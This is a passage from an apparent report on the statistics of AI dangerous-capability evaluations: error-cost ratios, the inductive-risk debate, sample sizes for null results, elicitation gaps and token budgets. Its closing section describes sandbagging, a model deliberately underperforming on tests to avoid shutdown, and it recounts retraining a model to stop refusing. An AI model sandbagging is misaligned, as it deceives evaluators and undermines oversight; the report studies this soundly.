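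The two approaches can give opposite answers. The table compares a miss-rate limit of 5% with the loss-ratio rule at L = 1,000, for tests with 90% specificity.

| Prior probability | Sensitivity | Odds after a clear result | With a 5% miss-rate limit | With the loss-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.0049 | Declare absence | Do not declare |
| 10% | 90% | 0.012 | Do not declare | Do not declare |
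| 0.5% | 96% | 0.0002 | Declare absence | Declare absence |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.0006 | Do not declare | Declare absence |

They disagree in the top row because the test is good but the capability was fairly likely to begin with, so about one declaration in 200 would be a false negative, roughly five times what the loss ratio allows. In the bottom row, the test is too weak to meet the miss-rate limit, but the capability was so unlikely beforehand that the weaker evidence is enough.

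One advantage of a miss-rate limit is that a regulator can enforce it without agreeing with the developer about the prior. Under a 5% limit, no more than 5% of models with the capability will pass, however common the capability is. But the limit alone does not determine what share of the models that pass are dangerous. It also depends on an unstated judgment about the relative harm of the two errors. With a 10% prior and 90% specificity, a 5% limit is right only if L is about 160. At L = 1,000, the limit would have to be about 0.8%. The choice between limiting the miss rate and requiring particular posterior odds also affects how much testing a developer must do. For a harm that appears in 1% of responses, Kaur calculates that a 5% miss rate takes 299 clean prompts, whereas moving from even odds to 100 to 1 that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% takes 915.

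Conventional limits often have no stated basis. Medical guidelines commonly call a five-year risk of another blood clot high if it exceeds 30%, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how such cutoffs were calculated. Setting a limit requires judging which error is more important to avoid, which Neyman called "a subjective matter" in his 1950 textbook.

### The argument from inductive risk

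Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists should make that judgment. Richard Rudner quoted Neyman's remark in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), which argues that they cannot avoid it:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
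4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner's examples are claims of absence. He argued that people should demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

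The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." He also insisted that value judgments are not evidence for or against a hypothesis. The loss-ratio rule is consistent with this, because L changes how low the odds must be without changing the odds themselves. A developer's fear of biological weapons is therefore a reason to demand more evidence, but it is not evidence that the model is more capable.

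Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists later reexamined the same liver slides and counted different numbers of tumors. In 1990 seven pathologists, working at the request of the paper industry, disagreed so often that they resorted to majority votes. If a pathologist classifies every borderline slide as harmless, there will be more false negatives, and regulators may then set limits too loose to protect the public. Classifying them all as cancerous will produce more false positives and may impose needless costs on industry.

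Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but it could not fully do so in the Dow study because slides from the two higher doses, where most of the borderline cases occurred, also showed other liver damage that pathologists recognized. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider the consequences of error when they classified a slide. An AI evaluator faces a similar choice in grading a flawed but possibly workable design for a virus. Grading all such designs as failures lowers the test's sensitivity before anyone calculates a probability.

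### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever must act. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs more confidence that the batch is safe than a veterinarian who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot suit both. Always applying the stricter standard would give the veterinarian the wrong answer. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the veterinarian can each decide whether it is high enough for their purpose.

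Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has thereby accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that the view does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

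Douglas's rat-liver example raises a more practical problem for Jeffrey, because a regulator who receives a probability cannot see how the pathologists treated the borderline slides. Parker offers a partial remedy in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Climate scientists often report ranges, such as 66–100% for an outcome they call "likely." A different choice in their methods might change a precise figure but leave the outcome in the same range, so ranges reduce the influence of such choices, though Parker does not claim they remove it.

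Philosophers still dispute the argument from inductive risk. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. But Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey. Henschen also defends the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that the argument blurs the difference between deciding what to believe and deciding what to do.

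Much of this disagreement does not apply to brain death and AI capabilities, because physicians and developers act on their declarations, and Jeffrey agreed that people who act must weigh the consequences of being wrong.

His reply matters more for what AI evaluators publish. Suppose that L is 50 when a company lets its own staff use a model, and 1,000 when it lets anyone download it. The odds of 0.012 in the worked example would justify dropping the safeguards for the staff but not for the public. A bare statement that the capability is absent would hide this difference. Kaur proposes that evaluators publish the likelihood ratio of a null result, along with the L and the prior odds behind their standard, so that readers with different stakes can redo the calculation.

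### Costs so large that no test suffices

As L grows, the permitted odds approach zero. If L were one million in the worked example, the test could miss no more than about eight in every million capable models. Demonstrating such sensitivity would require a vast collection of models known to have the capability. When a harmful output is so rare that a clean benchmark proves little, Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated more broadly that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

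When no test is good enough, the rule requires treating the capability as present. One can do this without believing that it is present. Jeffrey makes the same distinction about Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward justifies living as if God exists. In such arguments, he writes, "faith" means commitment to a course of action, not intellectual assent.

But if a false negative had infinite cost, the rule would be useless, because it would forbid a declaration whenever the probability of error was above zero. Physicians could never declare brain death, and developers would have to treat every model as having every dangerous capability. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, Pauker and Kassirer's method assumes that both costs are finite. That is reasonable here, because false positives also do serious damage. If physicians never declared brain death, patients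 waiting for organs would die. Anyone who proposes a very large L should therefore have estimated both costs, because L is the ratio between them.

### A disputed prior

People may agree on L and on the quality of a test but disagree about how likely the capability was before the test. A new AI model has no large group of similar models from which to calculate that prior. Diagnosing brain death has the same difficulty, since nobody knows how often patients who pass the early checks still have a functioning brain.

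Experts can disagree about the prior and still reach the same decision. With the test from the worked example and L at 1,000, a clear result is sufficient only if the prior was below about 0.9%. One expert might put the prior at 1% and another at 20%, but both should apply the safeguards. If their estimates were 0.5% and 50%, they would reach opposite conclusions and need either a stronger test or a better argument about the prior. Parker's case for ranges suggests a cautious policy for this situation, in which evaluators state the range of priors that the evidence supports and declare absence only if the result is sufficient at the top of that range.

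The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which uses no prior and selects the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If a false positive is a loss of one unit and a false negative is a loss of 1,000, always declaring absence loses 1,000 units when the capability is present. Following the test has an expected loss of at most 100, because the test misses a tenth of capable models. Always applying safeguards loses at most one. Among these policies, the rule selects permanent safeguards unless the test's sensitivity exceeds 99.9%.

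Jeffrey objected that a decision-maker who uses minimax in effect assumes the worst of all possible worlds, in which the probabilities are as unfavorable as they can be. He allowed that such caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. AI developers have some information about priors, such as how far the previous model fell short of the dangerous capability. If they ignored it, they would have to apply the same safeguards to a tiny model as to the most capable one, which is hard to defend.

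### Costs that fall on different people

In ordinary medical treatment, the same patient would suffer the harm from either error and can say how much each matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this weighting in their formula. For example, drugs that prevent blood clots can cause bleeding. A patient who weighs harm from the drug twice as heavily as harm from a clot should require twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment as a patient who weighs them equally.

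The two errors hurt different people. Restricting a harmless model costs the developer revenue, while missing a dangerous capability mostly hurts the public. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of a false positive but only 1% of the cost of a false negative. Its private L is then 10 instead of 1,000, and the odds of 0.012 are well below the limit of 0.1. The developer could follow the rule and still release a model that the public has good reason to want restricted, so L must include everyone's losses if the rule is to protect the public.

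Adding up everyone's losses raises a different problem for brain death. A false negative harms the patient, while a false positive harms families, hospitals and people waiting for organs. One donor can save several lives, so a simple sum could justify accepting weaker evidence of brain death for potential donors than for other patients. Most people would find that abhorrent. The loss-ratio rule cannot exclude it, because it compares total losses regardless of who suffers them. Hospitals need a separate principle that recipients' needs must not lower the standard of evidence for a donor. The American guideline offers some protection by barring anyone involved in recovering organs from the evaluation. A developer that tests its own model has no such separation between those who judge the evidence and those who gain from a declaration of absence.

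## What a series of failed attempts can show

Ten failed attempts are better evidence that a capability is absent than one, but how much better depends on how often a model with the capability would succeed. A model that succeeds half the time has about a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row, while one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 99% chance.

### Zero successes in *n* trials

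Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that one result does not change the chances of the next. The chance of *n* failures in a row is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

A model with a higher success rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three. Kaur credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*, titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

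AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the exact upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174, and the shortcut gives 0.58%. The shortcut is less accurate for small tests. After 20 clean trials, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 test components, so the upper bound on its error rate was 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper explicitly does not conclude that such errors never happen.

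A 95% bound means that evaluators who always calculate bounds this way will set them below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below a particular bound, because that claim would require a prior.

A clean run of 520 trials makes a rate of one in 100 implausible but is compatible with one in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would pass 59% of the time (0.999^520 ≈ 0.594). Kaur calls such a pass a false certification. If the model handled a million similar requests, it would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. Bringing the chance of false certification below 5% would take 2,995 trials, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

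| True rate | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Trials needed to bring that chance below 5% | Trials needed when L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

### Kaur's boundary

The last column applies the loss-ratio rule with even prior odds, so the clean result must be 100 times less likely from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. Kaur treats a model as acceptable if its harm rate is half the dangerous rate, because developers' safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Declaring a capability absent means comparing the dangerous rate with zero instead, which roughly halves the number of trials needed, from 9,204 to 4,603 when the dangerous rate is one in 1,000.

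The number of trials needed depends far more on how rare the harm is than on how severe it is. If the rate is ten times lower, the test needs ten times as many trials. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the first entry in the column only from 915 to 1,372, because each clean trial multiplies the odds by the same factor.

Kaur's boundary is the lowest harm rate at which a test of feasible size can meet a chosen standard of evidence. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only for harm rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. The standard for L = 100 raises the boundary to about 9 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular weapons capability falls below the boundary, since hardly anyone has measured those rates.

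When a test uses enough prompts for the suspected harm rate, finding no harmful answers can be surprisingly strong evidence against that rate. For example, suppose a model is tested on 520 prompts to see whether it gives harmful answers 1% of the time or only 0.5%. A single harmful answer would favor the lower rate, because a model at 1% should produce about five, and no harmful answers would favor it more strongly. But if the question is whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all, one is enough to show that it can.

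The boundary assumes that evaluators draw independent samples from the unmodified model, which some newer methods don't do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from deliberately less safe versions of a model, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method can estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

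*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare, severe behavior using only the model's answers. The method finds prompts that produce fairly severe behavior, searches near those for worse, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps. If each step kept the worst tenth of cases, six steps would reach events with a probability of one in a million. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models waste computing resources, for example by producing extremely long answers. The estimate holds only for the distribution of prompts the researchers constructed. The method also relies on behavior that gets worse by degrees, so nothing would guide the search toward a capability that gives no partial signs.

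Kaur wrote that adaptive methods could move the boundary if the work they need grows more slowly than the harm's rarity. Eshra and colleagues' method suggests this is possible for some behaviors. Nobody has yet shown it for a dangerous skill such as designing a pathogen.

### What counts as a trial

All these sample sizes are calculated for independent trials, but test authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

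Repeated samples cause a similar problem. In its report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic counted four harmful results among 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced harmful answers about half the time. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

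When an expert attacks a model and adapts each prompt to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial would need to start afresh, with another operator or random seed and nothing carried over. The failure of one campaign can still be strong evidence, depending on how often the campaign would succeed against both dangerous and acceptable models. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure would cut the odds of danger to a ninth, the same as about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would cut the odds only to two thirds.

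Evaluators cannot know the 90% figure without a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If a campaign finds the capability in the control in 20 out of 20 independent runs, the zero-success formula shows that its miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, so evaluators can claim a sensitivity of only about 86%. The worked example in the previous section required 99.2%. Demonstrating that would take about 370 runs without a miss, which is impractical for human experts, though perhaps not for automated testers. Even then, the result would apply to the new model only if its capability is as easy to draw out as the control's.

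### Testing against a threshold

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented a formal test for claims that a model lacks a capability in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate and initially assumes that the model's true rate is at or above it. The evaluator can conclude that the rate is lower only if the result would be improbable under that assumption. The test is one-sided, because only unusually few successes count against the assumption. A test with too few attempts leaves the presumption of danger in place, because even zero successes would not be improbable enough to reject it.

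With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, 299 trials with no successes are enough. The evaluator could instead run 473 trials and allow one success. One success proves that the model can do the task, but the test supports only the claim that the model's success rate is below the threshold.

Allowing one success makes a safe model more likely to pass. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the threshold, would pass the 299-trial test, which allows no successes, 74% of the time and the 473-trial test, which allows one, 92% of the time. The chance that a safe model passes is the test's power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

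Kaur assesses existing benchmarks more favorably, partly because the assessment uses a threshold of 1%, for which seven of the eight suites have enough prompts. But Kaur also finds that none of the eight could reliably detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. A developer may therefore have enough evidence to say that a model's harm rate is below 1% without being able to show that it is safer than the previous model.

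#### Stopping early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test.

In a sequential test, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after each trial. Suppose the ratio compares a dangerous success rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, a reduction of just under 1%, and each success multiplies it by ten. If the evaluator declares the rate acceptable when the ratio falls to 0.05, a run with no successes ends after 332 trials, and each success adds about 254 more. A model with a success rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of reaching that limit, however long the test goes on. The evaluator also sets an upper limit at which to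 stop and treat the model as dangerous.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, warn that repeatedly checking the results of a test designed for a fixed number of trials invalidates its usual error guarantees. Suppose a model fails the 299-trial test because it succeeds once. The developer extends the test to 473 trials, where one success is allowed, and if the model fails again, to 628, where two are allowed. Each rule has a 5% error rate by itself, but used in turn they give a model with a true success rate of 1% about a 9% chance of passing. Holmes and Walker propose calculating, as results arrive, how likely the full test is to reach a given verdict, and stopping when that probability is high enough.

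#### Testing for several capabilities

If evaluators test for ten capabilities and each test has a 5% chance of missing one that is just at the threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will miss its capability in a model that has all ten at that level, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This limits each test's error to 0.5% and raises the number of clean trials it needs from 299 to 528 at a threshold of 1%.

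Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict Simes correction. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies looser limits to the weaker ones. In its basic form, it can show that at least one of the ten capabilities is below its threshold, but not which one.

Whether a correction for multiple tests is necessary depends on the decision. If a developer removes a different safeguard each time it declares a capability absent, ten tests create ten chances of a harmful mistake. If the developer will release the model only after declaring all ten capabilities absent, no correction is needed, because the test for any capability the model has would miss it at most 5% of the time.

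### Rare inputs and worst cases

A model with a low average rate of dangerous outputs may still produce them every time on particular inputs. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) proves that testing a model only from the outside cannot, in general, rule out such inputs. Random sampling can estimate average performance without assumptions about how the model works, but a guarantee for every input requires them.

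Their proof can be illustrated with a program that takes 40-digit binary numbers, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. One version is harmless on every input. Another is dangerous on 1,001 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. An evaluator who tries 270 million inputs has at least a 75% chance of missing all the dangerous ones, and then the two versions look identical. Choosing inputs based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is harmless until the evaluator finds a dangerous input. Limiting the program's size does not help much either, since checking whether a number falls within a range takes very little code.

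The theorem covers only Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, though Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks. It also concerns the worst possible model, so it does not show that ordinary training produces models with such hidden regions. But a developer who claims that a model will never do something still needs a reason to think untested inputs resemble tested ones.

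Inputs that are rare in tests may be common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then used where it snows constantly. If a trigger for bad behavior appears in one test input in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, even if half of real inputs contain it. Srivastava calculates that evaluators can do better if they can detect the trigger inside the model and sample from real use.

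A finite number of tests can be enough when the system's structure is partly known. Wu and colleagues use the example of parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss an error less than once in 1,000 times. In ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that part of a program is safe, which reduces the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covered all but a thousandth of the cases, three million such runs on the remainder would be enough.

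Physicians have a similar advantage. Because a working brainstem normally responds to rising carbon dioxide, they can rely on a single apnea test instead of trying thousands of stimuli. AI evaluators know of no comparable stimulus that would reliably elicit a dangerous skill from a model that has it.

### Capabilities that grow between tests

When developers test a succession of models, a long run of null results may mean only that the tests have fallen behind the models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how late testers would notice that a threshold had been crossed. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assume that it rises by one level per time step. Tests for levels above an AI model's true level never detect anything, so testers can discover the crossing only with tests aimed between the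 threshold and that true level.

If tests detect danger at a constant rate *r* per level, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−*rd*), where *d* is how many levels the model is past the threshold. The table shows four scenarios in which danger eventually reaches level 10. Dense testing has four times the detection rate of sparse testing. In the last two rows, the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

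| Testing | Average delay when testers detect the crossing | Chance of never detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost zero |
| Sparse at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Dense up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Sparse up to level 6 | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

In the last row, the average delay is shorter than with sparse testing throughout, but only because the average excludes the many crossings that testers never detect. A developer who looked only at past delays would think that testing had improved. If the threshold is well above the level where testing becomes sparse, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

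These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that the detection rates of real evaluations are hard to estimate. The model also assumes a single scale of danger and no false alarms. It still offers a plausible practical lesson, that developers need some tests near their AI models' current level, to follow the trend, and others beyond the threshold. If they build only tests just below the threshold, an AI model could cross it without changing any result.

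### When a capability is not a rate

The calculations for a single model treat a capability as a rate of success over independent trials, which suits harmful outputs that a model produces occasionally. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took one answer to each question, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. The model was the same in both tests, but its harmful answers were too rare for one attempt to find.

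AI agents can behave the same way. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examines 13 combinations of model and task in which the agent caused damage in one to three of eight runs. An audit that ran each combination once would miss 80% of them.

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harm, so no single rate describes the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of harmful output for each prompt and used the highest values in a small sample to predict the highest in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for planning but too imprecise to support a declaration that depends on a factor of two.

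The rate assumption fails for a skill that appears only with the right tools, such as GPT-4 Turbo's skill at exploiting buffer overflows. If the first testers had made 1,000 independent attempts, they would have estimated the success rate at about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. That estimate would not have helped them predict the 71% success rate that better tools made possible. A statistical upper bound limits the success rate under only one setup, so it is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's view that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a capability.

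A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the probability that the setup could reveal the capability if the model had it. The chance that a capable model produces *n* failures is then

*(1 − c) + c(1 − p)ⁿ*

More trials shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Suppose evaluators are 90% confident in their setup, and a capable model would succeed in 1% of attempts if the setup worked. After 299 failures, the likelihood ratio against true absence is 0.145. After a million more, it has fallen only to 0.1. The developer in the previous section's example, with L at 1,000 and a 10% prior, needs a ratio of 0.009 and would never reach it by repeating the same test.

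Using different setups can lower this limit. If each setup has an independent 10% chance of being inadequate, two setups lower it to 1% and three to 0.1%. But the setups must have different weaknesses, so adding teams achieves little if they all lack the same debugging tool. Bova and colleagues note that a model may at first show a skill such as deception only in favorable settings, so evaluators may need to try many kinds of setting while the skill is developing.

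Physicians address the same problem by ruling out sedatives before they test any reflexes. A doctor who examined a heavily sedated patient a hundred times might never find a reflex, and would know little more than after the first examination.

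## Why a test can miss a capability that is there

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluator gets a model to do and what a determined user could get it to do. The gap widens when testers use weak prompts, leave out tools, make too few attempts, don't train the model further, or mistake refusals for inability. Techniques that people invent after the model's release widen it further. A model might also underperform on purpose.

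Like Barnett and Thiergart, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty without proving that a dangerous capability exists. How strongly a null result supports the absence of a capability depends on how far the model's actual ability could exceed the measured one, which varies enormously from task to task.

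### Weak prompts and missing tools

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and estimated how many times more computing power that training would have needed to produce the same improvement, a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain. If giving a model a web browser improves its score as much as training it with five times the computing power would, the browser's gain is five. Most of the techniques had gains above five, and some had gains above 20.

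| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None |
| Ask it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None |
| Train it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% |
| Run it as an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None |
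| Generate 100 answers and let a trained checker choose one | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have chosen benchmarks that made each technique look better than it was. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, and data from other models gave a much lower one. Developers have also since built reasoning and tool use into their models, so a current model would gain less from the same techniques. The finding about cost has held up better. Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so people who could never afford to train a leading model can still extend what it does.

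### Too few attempts and too small a budget

Recent studies have focused on how much computing a model may use on a task. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave larger budgets than usual to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The models attempted each task ten times and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In half of the attempts, they learned after each submission whether it was correct.

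| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain from the larger budget | Average gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
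| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. That rule makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it overstates how useful the model would be to someone who cannot recognize the right answer.

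Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 if it was not. Hackers often get this feedback without extra work, since they can see whether an attack worked. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus would have to try them in a laboratory to find out whether they worked.

The most worrying result for a declaration of absence comes from cybersecurity. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their maximum scores are unknown. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. If this pattern continues, a test with a fixed budget will understate the capabilities of each new generation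 by more than the last.

A small token budget can make an agent fail almost every attempt at a task it could often complete with more tokens. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens succeeded in one of 48 attempts to build a simulation, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With twice the budget, it succeeded in 32 of 62. After the first batch, the formulas for repeated trials would have put the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 9.5%, far below the 52% it achieved with the larger budget.

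However, more computing does not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a budget of five million tokens gave two models almost no extra benefit. One of them typically ran out of tokens when it failed, but simulations of different budgets indicated that it was using them unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on a benchmark of hacking tasks rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably score higher on a test of defensive security. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), removing the cut-off raised Claude Opus 5's score on one task from 0.713 to 0.929, where guessing scores 0.5, but most of the other agents fell short for reasons unrelated to the budget.

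So no single correction for small budgets would work. Evaluators have to increase the budget on the particular test they are using and see whether the score changes.

### Refusals and further training

A model's refusals can hide much of what it can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its researchers tested the version intended for release on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test with long written answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. The researchers then rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it rarely refused, and trained it further on biology with access to a web browser. The retrained model outscored the human experts on the same test.

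This improvement came partly from ending the refusals and partly from new ability. Further training can teach a model new things as well as reveal what it already knew, so success after training does not prove that the model already had the ability. If attackers can retrain the model, the distinction matters little in practice, because they would end up with the ability either way.

The study also shows that a null result can be stronger when testers try hard to avoid it. The retrained model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so Wallace and colleagues had another model insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. It still fell short of the experts. Having several copies of the model vote on the answer did not help either. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored below o3, an earlier model that the company had placed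 below its High threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for example to avoid being shut down. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). But *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* now lists sandbagging among the reasons developers' measurements fall short.

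Sandbagging is harder to correct than a weak prompt. Better prompts, more tools and larger budgets tend to narrow the gap between measured and actual capability when the model is doing its best, but they may not help at all if it is deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging could also mislead every team of testers at once.

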